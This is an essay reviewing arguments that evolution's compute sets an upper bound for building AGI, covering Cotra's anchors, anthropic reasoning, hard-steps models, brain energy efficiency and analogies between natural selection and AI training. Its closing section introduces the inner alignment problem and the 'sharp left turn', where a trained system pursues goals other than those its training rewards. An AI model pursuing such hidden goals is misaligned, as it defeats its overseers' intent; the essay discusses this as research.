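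A commenter on Sempere's post considered an intermediate case. If simulating the brains takes 10^25 operations per second, the engineers can use another 4 × 10^24 to simulate the environment without noticeably changing the total. Spread over the Earth's surface, this gives each ten-metre by ten-metre square about as much computing power as a high-end graphics card. But giving every worm its own graphics card would raise the computation required by about seven orders of magnitude.

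Shulman and Bostrom reply that a copy of nature is unlikely to be the best place to evolve intelligence. A world designed to reward abstract reasoning could be simpler and more effective. Cotra's report makes a similar point about training AI. Text and images take almost no computation to supply, and running a program that plays a video game takes roughly as much computation as running the game itself.

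This is a good reason to expect AGI to take fewer resources than a faithful rerun of evolution, but it weakens the claim that we know a rerun would work. We know that the real Earth produced intelligence, but not whether a Minecraft world would. Ahuja and Schmidt spent about 15 hours trying to work out the least detailed world that would be enough. They gave up partly because they would have been guessing at what evolution might have taken rather than measuring what it did take.

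Jennifer Lin's review of Cotra's report, which Ahuja and Schmidt summarise, adds that the simulated animals would need bodies to connect their brains to the world. The search would also have to cover as wide a range of brain designs as evolution did, and nobody knows how to specify that range. These points come without numbers, but they raise the same problem for the upper limit, because we can be more confident that a more faithful rerun of evolution would succeed but have less idea how much computation it would need.

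### Bounding and pinpointing

Shimi complained that a limit this high can't help anyone date AGI. Karnofsky answers by distinguishing pinpointing AGI, which means estimating when it will arrive, from bounding it, which means finding a date by which at least one method, however crude, should have become affordable. AGI can then be expected by that date, whether or not anyone finds a faster method. Epoch AI similarly describes Cotra's question about training one enormous model as a soft upper bound on when transformative AI will arrive by any route.

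On this reading, Yudkowsky can't refute the report just by predicting that someone will invent a better method, since a better method would only bring AGI sooner. He would have to show that the crude method might not work with any amount of compute, and he did argue this about networks like GPT-3. Karnofsky disagreed and thought something not too different from them was a strong contender for AGI.

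Cotra's overall date for AI is not purely an upper bound. She says that her estimates should come out too late because they ignore routes to AI that take less computation. But she also thinks that other distortions push the opposite way, and she ends up treating the result as a rough central estimate. The evolution anchor, to which she gives a weight of 10%, comes closer to being an upper bound.

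In the comments on Karnofsky's reply, someone asked what important claim anyone could make from a figure like 10^43 operations. Another commenter answered with a thought experiment. Suppose you have no idea whether AI will come in one year or in a thousand. Then you learn that, in a certain year, doing as much computation as all of evolution will cost $1,000 and take a few hours. Surely you would now think it less likely that AI will take hundreds of years longer than that, because any graduate student could rerun evolution, and humanity as a whole could do it millions of times.

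The first commenter replied that nobody had told us any such thing, and that making computation this cheap is much harder than making AGI. The numbers support his second claim. According to Astral Codex Ten, a dollar bought about 10^17 operations in 2020, so Cotra's 10^41 operations would have cost $10^24. For that to fall to $1,000, computing would have to become 10^21 times cheaper. If the price halved every two and a half years, as Cotra assumed, this would take about 175 years, and it is doubtful that chips can improve for that long. The thought experiment shows that the figure is evidence for someone who thinks AGI might be a thousand years away, but is little help to someone choosing between 2035 and 2060.

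Another reply in the thread was that an upper limit on the compute needed can matter even if nobody ever reaches it. Suppose every government bans AI experiments more than ten times larger than the biggest so far, and someone then proves that one a hundred times larger than the biggest would produce human-level AI. We should then expect human-level AI sooner, even with the ban in place, because an experiment of the permitted size may well be enough too, either already or after a decade or so of research. The sceptic accepted that tenfold reductions in compute are common, but said that a reduction by a factor of 10^20 would almost certainly mean a different kind of algorithm, and that the compute the old one needed would then be very weak evidence about the new one.

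He has a point, although the defenders don't need the two algorithms to be alike. They only need a reason to think the true requirement is below the upper limit, because a lower limit then rules out more of the high requirements. How much this should change a forecast depends on the probabilities the forecaster assigns to the possible requirements below the limit, and evolution provides no evidence about those.

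Karnofsky told Shimi that, on the report's assumptions, the evolution anchor alone still gives about a 50% chance of transformative AI this century. This claim is more useful than the one about $1,000, but it depends on much more than evolution. Cotra expects better algorithms to lower the requirement from 10^41 to about 10^36 by 2100, and she expects spending on AI to grow enormously. When Astral Codex Ten assumed slower growth in spending and slower improvement in chips, the anchor implied that transformative AI probably wouldn't arrive this century, even with faster progress in algorithms. Karnofsky also accepts that someone who expects AGI soon for other reasons needn't change their mind because of the report.

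### Why our own existence is weak evidence

If sonar were extremely hard to evolve, we probably wouldn't find any on Earth, so finding it is evidence that it isn't extremely hard. Shulman points out that we can't reason about intelligence this way. Even if only one planet in a billion produced intelligent life, the inhabitants of that planet would find that evolution had succeeded. This is an observation selection effect, a bias in evidence that arises because only some outcomes leave anyone to observe them.

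Shulman and Bostrom compare two extreme possibilities. Human-level intelligence might evolve on most planets that have life, or on only one in 10^1000 of them. In the second case, engineers who reran evolution once would almost certainly fail. They would have to simulate a vast number of planets, so any estimate of the computation needed that was based on one planet would be far too low.

Philosophers have two main rules for reasoning about cases like this, and they give different answers. Under the self-sampling assumption, you should reason as if you were picked at random from all the observers of your kind who actually exist. Under the self-indication assumption, you should also favour theories on which more observers like you exist.

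Shulman and Bostrom illustrate them with a coin toss. If the coin lands heads, God creates ten people in rooms numbered 1 to 10. If it lands tails, he creates a thousand people in rooms numbered 1 to 1,000. You wake up in one of the rooms and then learn that its number is 10 or lower.

With self-sampling alone, you start by thinking heads and tails equally likely. Everyone is in a low-numbered room after heads, but only one person in a hundred is after tails, so learning that your room number is low makes heads a hundred times as likely as tails. If you add self-indication, you start by thinking tails a hundred times as likely as heads, because tails creates a hundred times as many people who might be you. Learning that your room number is low then brings you to even odds.

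In the case of evolution, planets take the place of the rooms. Under self-sampling, the fact that we evolved is no evidence about whether evolution is easy or hard, since every evolved observer sees the same thing either way. (This assumes that we count ourselves among evolved observers, and the rule doesn't settle whom to count.) Self-indication very strongly favours easy evolution, because it produces so many more observers. Shulman and Bostrom say that even if the other evidence favoured hard evolution by a trillion trillion to one, someone using this rule should still bet "ten billion dollars against a cent" that the hard-evolution view was wrong.

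This rule doesn't imply that intelligence evolves as easily as possible, though. Intelligence appeared late in the Earth's history and we see no sign of aliens, and both facts would be surprising if it evolved quickly everywhere. So the rule allows intelligence to be some orders of magnitude rarer than once per solar system, but not a thousand orders of magnitude rarer.

Self-indication has the strange consequence that if you give any chance at all to a universe with infinitely many observers like you, you must be certain that you live in one. A commenter in *[Link] How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?* replied that the problem may be careless use of infinity and not the rule itself. Even so, the rule makes us nearly certain that intelligence is easy, almost regardless of the fossils, so we can learn very little from evolutionary history if we accept it. People who want to learn from that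 history have to interpret it under self-sampling.

### Octopuses and crows

Our existence guarantees only that intelligence evolved on our own branch of the tree of life. Clever animals on other branches are therefore ordinary evidence about how easily such cleverness evolves, just as animals with sonar are evidence about how easily sonar evolves.

The last common ancestor of humans and octopuses was a tiny wormlike creature that lived at least 560 million years ago and had a very primitive nervous system. Octopuses went on to evolve more nervous tissue for their body size than fish or reptiles have, along with good memories and the ability to use tools. Crows separated from our line about 300 million years ago. Shulman and Bostrom describe a crow called Betty who, without training, bent a straight wire into a hook to pull a bucket of food out of a tube. Elephants separated from our line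 about 100 million years ago and are also impressively intelligent.

These lines are unlikely to have all independently got through a step that almost never happens, so Shulman and Bostrom conclude that getting from a primitive nervous system to a brain like a crow's is probably not extremely hard. Their conclusion is useful to engineers because it covers much of the part of evolution that resembles their own task. Whether the first cell was a fluke matters less to engineers, because they already have computers.

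Large gaps remain at both ends of that stretch. All these animals inherited neurons from the same ancestor, and those neurons may have been unusually easy to build on. Eyes, for comparison, evolved many times in very different forms, but all of them use light-sensitive proteins that the common ancestor already had. If the wormlike ancestor had a similar hidden advantage for evolving brains, every clever animal on Earth would owe its brain to the same piece of luck.

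Only our own lineage has reached human-level intelligence. This is weaker evidence than it seems that such intelligence is hard to evolve, because the first species to reach it may prevent others from following, and humans have driven many of their competitors extinct. But crow brains may work in a way that can't be extended to human abilities, just as a chess program can beat any human player without being a step towards general intelligence.

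Intelligent animals may also have shared some luck partway through their evolution. A commenter on Mark Xu's 2021 summary of the subject used fairly old fossil data to argue that land animals' brains stopped growing relative to their body size throughout the age of the dinosaurs. If so, crows, elephants and humans all benefited from the same asteroid, so they aren't really independent cases. Octopuses might be, but their soft bodies leave little fossil evidence to check.

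### What the timing adds

The physicist Brandon Carter noticed a coincidence between two lengths of time. Life on Earth took about 4 billion years to produce a technological civilisation, and the planet will be habitable for about 5.5 billion years in total. The sun's lifespan determines the second figure, and there is no obvious reason why evolution should take a similar length of time.

If intelligence usually took much less than 4 billion years to evolve, we would expect to have appeared earlier in the Earth's history. If it usually took much longer than a planet lasts, the few civilisations that did appear would still have appeared in the time available, as ours did. Carter concluded that intelligence probably takes far longer than most planets have, and so hardly ever evolves. His argument is evidence against intelligence evolving very easily, so it matters to anyone who uses the self-sampling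 rule to defend the ceiling.

The dates also limit how many lucky events could have occurred. A step is hard if it would normally take longer than the planet's whole habitable life. The economist Robin Hanson compares such steps to locks. Someone has one hour to open five combination locks by trial and error, and the locks take 0.01, 0.1, 1, 10 and 100 hours on average. We hear only about people who open all five in time. One of them might have taken 0.005, 0.09, 0.25, 0.28 and 0.32 hours. The times reveal which two locks are easy, but the other three look alike, even though the hardest takes a hundred times longer on average than the easiest of the three. A lock that took a million years on average would look the same too.

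The time left at the end of the hour is also about as long as the time spent on a hard lock, so someone who has to open many hard locks will nearly always finish just before the hour is up.

For n hard steps, the chance of completing them all within a time t is proportional to t^n. So among planets that complete all the steps within a habitable period T, the proportion that have done so by time t is (t/T)^n. We appeared about four-fifths of the way through the Earth's habitable period. With one hard step, 80% of successful planets would be at least this early. With three steps the figure is 51%, with seven it is 21%, and with twenty it is about 1%. With hundreds, almost no successful planets would be this early.

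The model can also be used to estimate how many hard steps came recently. If there were seven and the last has only just happened, the other six would be scattered at random over the previous 4.4 billion years under the model. The chance that any of them falls within the 6 million years since our ancestors separated from those of chimpanzees is about 1 in 120. Shulman and Bostrom therefore say with confidence that this period contained at most one hard step. Shulman suggests that, with so few hard steps near the end, AI at the level of a mouse or a chimp might give us little warning of human-level AI.

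Xu goes further, estimating about five hard steps in all and concluding that scaling up a brain from the ancestor we share with chimpanzees probably didn't involve any. The model doesn't quite support this, because if the last hard step produced beings able to ask how hard their evolution was, we should expect that step to be recent, however rare it is. The timing gives a fairly good limit on the number of hard steps but no limit on how hard each one was. As Xu warns, we can't tell from the dates whether a step normally takes a billion years or a hundred billion.

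Ahuja and Schmidt report Erdil's attempt to correct the evolution anchor for this luck. He starts from a model by Hanson, who estimates that about one planet in 10^20 gives rise to a civilisation that expands through space. For engineers, running one Earth for longer would be much more efficient than running 10^20 Earths. With six hard steps, the chance of success grows with the sixth power of time, so one planet given about 2,000 times as long would do as well as 10^20 planets. With three steps, it would need about 5 million times as long. Erdil concludes that the correction is probably no more than six orders of magnitude, which would raise Cotra's figure to 10^47 at most.

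He also suggests that the correction could be zero. If the hard steps were evenly spaced, the last one came about 300 million years ago, whereas he thinks everything important to general intelligence evolved in the last 10 million. Engineers could then avoid repeating the hard steps. But this argument, like Xu's conclusion, rests on the doubtful assumption that the final stretch to human intelligence was not a hard step. The limit of six orders of magnitude also depends on Hanson's estimate of how common civilisations are. If the true figure were one planet in 10^1000, six hard steps would add about 167 orders of magnitude, and evolution's cost would no longer be a useful ceiling.

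## The view that engineers copy what evolution made

Engineers don't have to rerun evolution, because intelligent animals already exist, and engineers can study how they work and copy whatever they understand.

In his answer to Shimi, Cannell said he was not surprised that evolution and research take different paths, since evolution itself would take a different path if it started again under slightly different conditions. But he pointed out that engineers know about brains, so what evolution produced affects what they build. He described deep learning, which trains neural networks with many layers, as partly reverse engineering of the brain, and said that DeepMind does this explicitly. He therefore thinks the burden of proof lies more with people who deny a correlation.

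He also gave an extreme case, in which one search fully reverse-engineers the result of another and so reaches the same endpoint, whatever path it took.

If engineers copied a brain completely, we could estimate how many operations per second their machine would need, because it would be doing what a brain does. We could also estimate how much experience it would need, because people learn what they know in a few decades. But we couldn't use the amount of searching evolution did to estimate how long the copying would take. Cannell's argument therefore supports estimates like Moravec's, or Cotra's anchor based on the first 32 years of a human life, but not the evolution anchor. Cannell favours the human-lifetime figure but adds an unknown factor for the work of finding the right design, and that factor is a large part of what a forecaster wants to know.

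Shimi replied that DeepMind works extremely differently from evolution. In Shimi's view, people who reverse-engineer a brain have to understand what they are looking at, so their path depends on human insight. Cannell agreed that the paths differ but said they are still correlated, and that the brain's efficiency becomes relevant once people are copying the brain.

Shimi and Cannell are partly arguing about different things. Shimi gives a good reason not to predict how long the engineers' search will take from how long evolution's took, but this is no reason to doubt that a copy will resemble the original. Cannell's extreme case requires fully reverse-engineering a brain, which nobody has done. A partial copy need only resemble the original in the parts that people copied, so we need to know what AI researchers took from biology.

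### What AI researchers took from biology

In *Neuroscience Inspired Artificial Intelligence*, DeepMind co-founder Demis Hassabis (2017) calls the human brain "the only existing proof that such an intelligence is even possible". If neuroscientists found that a new kind of biological computation was critical to a mental ability, he would consider it an excellent candidate for use in AI.

In *What have we learned about artificial intelligence from studying the brain?*, Samuel Gershman (2024) checked the original papers to see how often this had happened. He concluded that the brain had loosely inspired AI researchers, but that ideas had mostly gone from AI to neuroscience.

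The best evidence that engineers copy evolution is the convolutional network, which dominated computer vision for years. In 1959 the physiologists David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel reported that some cells in the visual cortex respond to light only at particular places on the retina. They later proposed a hierarchy in which cells at higher stages respond to more complicated features and are less sensitive to their exact position. Fukushima (1980), in *Neocognitron*, built a network with the same kind of hierarchy and wrote that the visual nervous system had suggested its structure. He also hoped the network would help explain the brain.

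Fukushima added a feature that he could not find in the brain. He arranged the cells in sheets and gave every cell in a sheet the same pattern of input connections, shifted to a different position. If one cell learned to detect a corner, all the cells in its sheet could too. He admitted that nobody knew whether real connections between neurons develop like this. Gershman points out that Hubel and Wiesel's measurements were already evidence against a shared pattern, because the cells they recorded from responded to areas that differed in shape and ranged from 4 to 10 degrees of vision in width.

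This unbiological assumption was very useful. Le Cun, Boser and colleagues (1989), in *Handwritten Digit Recognition with a Back-Propagation Network*, trained a network to read handwritten postcodes. It had 98,442 connections, but many of them shared values, so training had to set only 2,578 separate numbers. This made the network more likely to cope with digits it had never seen. Its error rate was 1% when it was allowed to reject about 9% of the digits as too doubtful.

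Le Cun and his colleagues defended the design by arguing that a feature detector useful in one part of an image would probably be useful in other parts too. They noted the resemblance to Fukushima's network but cited no physiology, and they credited the sharing of connections to earlier work on neural networks. So the general layout appeared in biology first, but sharing connections, which made the network practical, went against the biological evidence.

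Temporal-difference learning has a more tangled history. It is a way of learning to predict rewards that arrive late. Let V(s) be the learner's prediction, in situation s, of all the reward still to come. The learner then moves to a new situation s′ and receives a reward r on the way. It changes its earlier prediction by

α[r + V(s′) − V(s)]

where α is a small number that sets the speed of learning. Suppose a chess player thinks she has a 60% chance of winning, and one move later thinks it is only 40%. With α at 0.1, she lowers her estimate for the earlier position to 58% straight away, without waiting for the end of the game.

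Andrew Barto, who developed these methods with Richard Sutton, told Communications of the ACM that the algorithm is based on animal learning theory, in which things that predict a reward come to act as rewards themselves. A dog that has learned to expect food after a bell can learn to respond to a light that comes before the bell.

But an engineer had already used the method. Sutton wrote in 1988 that its earliest and best-known use was in Arthur Samuel's 1959 checkers program, which compared its evaluations of successive positions and used the difference to correct the earlier evaluation. Sutton and Barto note in *A Temporal-Difference Model of Classical Conditioning* that engineers had also been the first to describe the learning rule in Rescorla and Wagner's model, the leading psychological model of conditioning.

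Gershman compares two of Sutton and Barto's publications on conditioning, from 1981 and 1990. Both relied on largely the same experiments, but only the later one used temporal-difference learning. He argues that if the animal data had been a powerful source of inspiration, Sutton and Barto might have found the algorithm in 1981. Instead, they spent the years in between working out the structure of the problem. The evidence that dopamine behaves like the algorithm's error signal came later.

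A theory of animal learning can suggest what problem to solve without supplying the solution, so this doesn't contradict Barto. A first-person account in Royal Holloway's *Turing Award 2025* gives another example. Its author started from a mathematical theory of decisions and asked how a small animal facing a decision problem could learn to act well without knowing the problem's structure. He imagined the animal to help him think and took no measurements from real ones.

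Biology played a smaller part in three other important methods:

- **Experience replay** stores a program's past experiences and trains on them again, often in random order. Long-Ji Lin introduced it in the early 1990s, because using each experience only once was wasteful. In 1994, recordings from rats showed that cells in the hippocampus, a part of the brain involved in memory, tended to repeat their waking patterns of activity during sleep. DeepMind's 2015 paper on Atari games called replay "biologically inspired", but engineers had been using it for more than twenty years by then.
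- **Attention** controls how much each word in a text affects a network's handling of every other word. Bahdanau, Cho and Bengio introduced a version in 2014 because translation networks were squeezing each sentence, however long, into a list of numbers of fixed length. The 2017 paper that introduced the transformer argued for relying on attention alone, largely because this made it possible to process all the words at once during training. Neither argument depended on how brains work.
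- **Backpropagation** is the calculation that gives gradient descent its direction for each parameter, using the chain rule from calculus. Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams, who made it popular in 1986, wrote that in its existing form it was not a plausible model of learning in brains.

Cannell is right that brains have influenced the design of AI, but "reverse engineering" overstates how much. Today's language models rely heavily on transformers and backpropagation, to which neuroscience contributed little beyond the original idea of a network of simple, neuron-like units. We can't work out from that idea alone how many units an AGI will need.

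Gershman also doubts that anyone can learn how the brain computes just by looking at it. A brain has an enormous number of details, and researchers need a theory of what it computes before they can tell which to copy. This supports Shimi's view, because it means even copying depends on insight. Gershman prefers to look for convergence. If engineers invent a method and neuroscientists later find it in the brain, that is a good clue the engineers are on the right track.

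### The minimum energy for computing

Cannell has another reason to expect AI to resemble brains, even if nobody copies them. If brains are nearly as efficient as physics allows, engineers who want efficient machines will end up building something similar. He and Yudkowsky disagree about whether brains are that efficient.

A bit of computer memory can be in either of two states. Erasing it means putting it into a standard state regardless of which one it was in before, so two possibilities become one. Physics doesn't allow the lost information to disappear, so it has to pass into the surroundings, along with some heat. The physicist Rolf Landauer showed in 1961 that the heat must be at least

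kT ln 2

where T is the absolute temperature and k is Boltzmann's constant, which converts temperatures into energies. At room temperature this is about 0.02 electronvolts (eV), or 3 × 10^−21 joules.

In *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*, Yudkowsky claims that the brain computes about half a million times less efficiently than this limit allows. He attributes this to the thousands of ions that each stretch of a neuron has to pump across its membrane before it can fire again. If he is right, an ideal machine could do the same computing as a 20-watt brain on 40 millionths of a watt.

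He compares the brain with ATP synthase, a rotating enzyme that may be close to 100% efficient after more than 1.5 billion years of evolution. Neurons are younger, and the brain's "software" for general intelligence is much younger than neurons. He therefore expects the software to be wasteful too, and is confident that it is less than 1% efficient.

Cannell's reply, *Brain Efficiency*, starts with reliability. At 0.02 eV per bit, he argues, random heat would make a switch give the wrong result almost half the time. At 0.1 eV the error rate falls to about 1%, and at 1 eV errors are extremely rare. A useful conventional computer therefore needs up to about 50 times the Landauer minimum energy for each bit.

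He then works out how much power a brain would need. He treats a nerve fibre as a chain of tiny switches, about one per nanometre, each of which loses energy whenever a bit passes. His figures imply roughly a million kilometres of fibres in the brain, carrying about 10 bits per second. That would take about 1 watt, or 0.1 watt if the signals can be less reliable.

Synapses, the connections between neurons, also need energy. Cannell assumes that a synapse in effect multiplies two numbers and represents the result by the amount of electric charge that flows. If N charged particles cross on average, the number varies randomly by about √N. Distinguishing 256 levels, which is 8 bits of precision, therefore takes about 256², or 65,000, particles. Cannell uses 100,000, which puts the minimum energy for one multiplication at several thousand electronvolts. He estimates a total of between 0.1 and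 1 watt for all the synapses in a brain.

The figures for the fibres and the synapses add up to between 0.2 and 2 watts. Cannell puts the brain's actual consumption at 10 watts, which is only 5 to 50 times as much.

### Which limit?

*The Brain is Not Close to Thermodynamic Limits on Computation* disputes each step. A reliable switch needs more energy to hold a bit securely, but a machine can recover most of that energy when it erases the bit. Moving a bit requires no minimum amount of energy. A hard drive drifting through space carries its data any distance without using energy, and whoever launched it could in principle recover the launch energy by slowing it down.

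The post also argues that multiplication doesn't require varying amounts of charge. A digital machine that multiplies two 8-bit numbers and then discards them has to erase at most 16 bits, which takes 0.32 eV. The post puts Cannell's figure for the same operation at about 6,000 eV, nearly 20,000 times as much.

This difference is large enough to explain the whole dispute. If we divide Cannell's minimum for the synapses by 20,000 and count no energy for moving bits, the brain uses between 200,000 and 2 million times the resulting minimum. Yudkowsky's figure of half a million falls in that range. So he and Cannell could agree about everything that happens in a neuron and still disagree about how efficient it is, because they are comparing it with different machines.

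Cannell replied in the comments that he had meant conventional computers, which throw away the energy in each bit they erase. Engineers know how to build these, and the brain is one too. The 0.32 eV multiplication needs a reversible computer, which recovers nearly all its energy and erases no intermediate results. He said that hardly anyone is working on reversible computers and that they may never be practical at room temperature. But he accepted that he should have written "limits for conventional computation".

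With that correction, his calculation is the better guide to the chips engineers can expect soon, and Yudkowsky's figure is a reasonable estimate of the distance to the limit set by physics. However, Cannell's limit is less secure than a law of thermodynamics, because an invention could remove it. According to the post, some superconductors already work at the temperature of liquid nitrogen, so a cooled computer could move bits with very little energy loss.

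### Energy per operation and operations per task

A commenter told Cannell that he was missing the point, because neurons save energy by running slowly and computational efficiency is what matters. Cannell answered that Yudkowsky's claim was specifically about energy, and that Yudkowsky had used it as evidence that brains are inefficient in general.

Both of them have a point. Energy efficiency is about the energy used for each operation, while computational efficiency is about the number of operations needed for a task. A clerk who multiplies 365 by 40 by adding up forty 365s is using a bad method, even if he uses very little ink for each figure. Biological anchors are based on counts of operations, so whether an AGI could manage with fewer than a brain depends on how good the brain's method is. If Cannell is right about energy, he has removed one of Yudkowsky's reasons for thinking that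 this method is poor, but he hasn't shown that it is good.

*Brain Efficiency* contains some evidence about the brain's method. Cannell and Yudkowsky both start from the fact that quick perception leaves time for only about a hundred steps in sequence. Cannell infers that the brain uses close to the smallest possible number of steps, whereas Yudkowsky concluded that a fast serial machine could do the work in fewer operations. These conclusions are compatible, because a method with few steps in sequence can still use a huge number of operations at each step.

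Cannell objects that serial machines have to fetch data from memory, which takes a lot of time and energy when the memory is large. A brain stores its connection strengths in the synapses that use them. He estimates that a graphics chip reading a brain's worth of connection strengths from separate memory 100 times a second would use 300 kilowatts on that alone. This is a good argument for putting memory and processing in the same place, but it doesn't show that a mind needs as many connections as a brain has.

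Cannell also compares how much experience brains and machines need. DeepMind's AlphaZero matched human champions at Go after about 40,000 games, which is also his estimate for a professional's whole training. But AlphaZero examined at least ten times as many imagined positions for each move as a professional does. In language, he calculated that models of GPT-3's type would need 1,000 to 10,000 times as many words as a person to match human performance. This suggests that AI researchers could still use the brain to find ways of learning from less data, though it doesn't show how many operations that would take.

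Cannell's broadest argument rests on the success of deep learning. He writes that evolution and engineering are very different processes that have converged on similar solutions, which suggests that the solutions are efficient. But he also calls deep learning reverse engineering of the brain. If engineers copied the brain, they did not arrive at its design independently, so the similarity is weaker evidence that the design is good. The success of the copied ideas is still some evidence, since researchers tried many others that did worse. The less engineers copied, the stronger his argument from convergence is and the weaker his argument from causal influence.

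Cannell admits that the brain is probably inefficient at tasks that became important only recently, such as multiplying large numbers. *Brain Efficiency* also leaves out how well the brain's learned algorithms suit their tasks, and he later called his argument that the brain's software is efficient "softer and less quantitative" than his argument about its hardware. A forecast of how much computation AGI needs depends mainly on the software.

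### What an efficient brain would mean for copying it

Cannell thinks that if brains are near the practical limit of efficiency, AGI will have to become brain-like. It would first become feasible near the end of Moore's law, the long trend towards denser and cheaper chips, and would use computation and data in roughly the way a brain does.

But the first AGI doesn't have to be energy-efficient. Cannell estimates that about a thousand graphics chips could run a thousand brain-sized models, if we knew how to design them, at about a kilowatt each or less. That could be a hundred times what a brain uses, but it is no more than an electric heater uses. Gershman once suggested to the directors of a new institute at Harvard that, if they wanted biologically inspired AI, they should limit the institute's computers to the wattage of a light bulb. They didn't take his advice, and companies trying to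 build AGI have even less reason to. A commenter on *Brain Efficiency* also expected algorithms as capable as the brain's to come before hardware as efficient as the brain.

Cannell estimates that if the brain is instead a million times worse than the practical limit, hardware could keep improving for perhaps two decades after matching the brain. The brain would then be a poor guide to what machines eventually look like. Copying it could still be the quickest way to the first AGI, because engineers could start from a design that already works, though wastefully, rather than having to find an efficient one.

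The number of operations matters more to a forecaster. Someone who could copy the brain's method would need roughly as many operations as the brain uses, whether or not the method is wasteful. If the method is close to the best possible, engineers using any other method would need at least about that many too. If it is wasteful, engineers who find a better one could need far fewer, but we can't work out how many from what we know about the brain's use of energy.

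## The view that evolution is being compared with the wrong part of AI development

People who compare evolution with AI development don't always mean the same part of AI development. They may mean the researchers, gradient descent, or a program that automatically searches for new designs and trains each one to see how well it learns.

The choice matters because an animal's mind develops in two stages. Natural selection changes the genome over many generations, and the brain that the genome builds then learns for a lifetime. Each counterpart for natural selection puts these stages in different places:

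| Counterpart of natural selection | Genome | Lifetime of learning | Adult mind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Researchers revising their designs | The code that builds and trains a network | One training run | The trained network |
| Gradient descent | The network's parameters | What the network works out in use, with its parameters fixed | The network partway through a task, with what it has worked out so far |
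| An automated search over designs | The design that the search varies | One training run for each design | The trained network |

Two of Cotra's anchors belong to different rows. Her human-lifetime anchor treats a training run as a lifetime of learning, so it applies only if researchers already have a good design. Her evolution anchor is the compute needed to find that design by automated search, including the lifetimes of all the designs that failed.

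### The genome as code

In *Against evolution as an analogy for how humans will create AGI* (2021), the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes argues that people who liken gradient descent to natural selection are probably wrong about how AGI will be built. He calls the search procedure the outer algorithm and the algorithm it finds the inner algorithm. When a program learns to play Pac-Man, for example, gradient descent is the outer algorithm and the trained player is the inner one.

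In his definition, AGI development fits the evolution analogy only if it has three ingredients:

- An automated outer algorithm searches for an inner algorithm.
- The outer algorithm does most of the design work, and people can't tell how the result works.
- The inner algorithm is the AGI by itself and doesn't need the outer one in order to answer a question.

Human evolution has all three. A person with a hard question to answer doesn't have to wait for natural selection to improve their descendants.

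Byrnes thinks AGI could easily have two of these ingredients, but probably not all three. Researchers might write the learning algorithm themselves and let a program adjust a few settings, such as the number of layers, in which case the outer algorithm would no longer be the main designer. Or the AGI might keep changing its own parameters as it thinks, which would make the outer algorithm part of the AGI. He believes people learn this second way, and that someone whose brain stopped changing would be like an amnesiac, unable to follow a conversation.

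He prefers the comparison in the first row of the table, where the genome corresponds to the programmers' code and engineers take the place of natural selection.

He supports this with two arguments from past practice. The first is about how engineers imitate nature. People who wanted a machine with flapping wings studied animals and aerodynamics, then built and tested designs, rather than breeding generations of machines and keeping the best fliers. The Wright brothers likewise took ideas from soaring birds. Researchers on artificial photosynthesis use automated searches only for narrow questions, such as which molecule to put in a particular place.

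His second argument is that people invented and programmed every well-known learning algorithm, including convolutional networks and temporal-difference learning. He thinks this is because automated search works best for programs that are quick to run and too complicated to write by hand. A program that labels photographs, for example, can run thousands of times a second and has to handle details like the shapes and colours of trucks. Learning algorithms, by contrast, can take weeks to run on a supercomputer and depend on a few general principles, such as that nearby things tend to be related.

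If each candidate AGI needed months to learn about the world, an automated search would get only a few dozen results. Byrnes thinks these would be enough to adjust settings but far too few to invent a new way of learning.

The argument from flight is the weaker of the two. It gives us reason to think engineers are unlikely to breed an AGI from scratch. But an aeroplane has no part like a neural network, in which an automatic procedure sets billions of values, so we can't use the argument to decide whether to compare natural selection with the researchers or with gradient descent. The argument about learning algorithms is more relevant, though finding a good learning algorithm by automated search would count against it.

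Language models are a harder case for Byrnes, who admits that GPT-3's trained network is a learning algorithm of a sort, because its earlier layers pick up information from a text and its later layers use it. He says the evolution analogy might hold if a trained network had a great deal of knowledge and could extend it indefinitely without further training.

He doubted this would happen, for two reasons. Training would give such a network little need to learn, since a network that already contains knowledge of biology can pass a biology quiz without reading the textbook. Engineers would also have to solve the main problem of AGI twice, because both gradient descent and the network itself would need to be able to build up knowledge.

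Language models have since moved closer to his exception. Current models can work through unfamiliar problems by writing out long chains of reasoning while their parameters stay fixed, although they usually need more training to improve permanently. Both of the first two rows are partly right for these models, because people wrote the learning algorithm, but gradient descent produced a model that also does some learning itself.

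### Why human abilities jumped

Human technology hardly changed for most of our history and then advanced enormously in a few thousand years, while our brains stayed much the same. Some AI researchers expect AI to make a similar jump, which they call a "sharp left turn". They reason that natural selection produced brains that could gain abilities much faster than selection could add them. They think gradient descent might likewise produce something inside a network that improves much faster than gradient descent can improve it.

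Pope thinks the human jump had a cause that AI training lacks. When most animals die, nearly everything they learned is lost, and only their genes pass to the next generation. Humans avoided this loss when they began to pass on knowledge through culture.

He estimates the size of the effect by assuming that a brain makes two small changes to itself every second. Over a generation of 20 years, that is about 1.2 billion changes, while natural selection has changed the genome once. Even if only one ten-thousandth of what people learn survives in their culture, culture would still advance about 100,000 times faster than genes.

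This calculation counts one change in a brain as equal to one generation of selection, and nobody knows how to measure either. But even if the estimate were wrong by a factor of a thousand, culture would still be a hundred times faster.

AI developers don't throw away learning on that scale. Pope points out that they put most of their computation into one large training run, whereas evolution's equivalent would be to train millions of small networks and delete each of them. Developers usually start from scratch with each new model, but each model uses several times as much computation as the one before. If every model uses ten times as much as its predecessor, all the earlier models together used only a ninth as much as the newest one, so reusing all that work would make little difference.

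He argues that to repeat the human jump, a developer would have to build a learner inside the system, give it about a billion times as much optimisation power as the outer search, and leave it unsupervised. Researchers have tried two-level searches, but with a far smaller imbalance. One well-known method used 10 to 40 times as much computation in the inner level as in the outer, and later researchers got about the same performance after removing nearly all of the inner computation.

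Pope still thinks AI could improve very quickly, because AI systems might speed up AI research or collect the training data they need. He expects either process to cause a smaller jump than human culture did, and he thinks researchers can study it in advance on existing systems.

The second process is quite similar to culture. Whatever a language model works out during a task is normally lost when the task ends, unless someone stores it or trains a model on it. If developers found a good way to keep this knowledge, models could build on one another's work as people do. However, companies use nowhere near a billion times more computation to run models than to train them, so they have much less discarded learning to recover than early humans had.

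### Goals that differ from what training rewards

Yudkowsky refuses to use evolution to estimate how much computation AGI will need, but he uses it to predict what an AGI will want. He needs a separate reason to think the two searches shape goals in similar ways.

*Risks from Learned Optimization* (Hubinger et al., 2019) argues that a search for a system that scores well on one objective may find a system that pursues a different one. The paper calls the task of making the two objectives match the "inner alignment problem". It uses human evolution to show that they can differ, since evolution selected humans for spreading their genes, but most people don't aim to do that.

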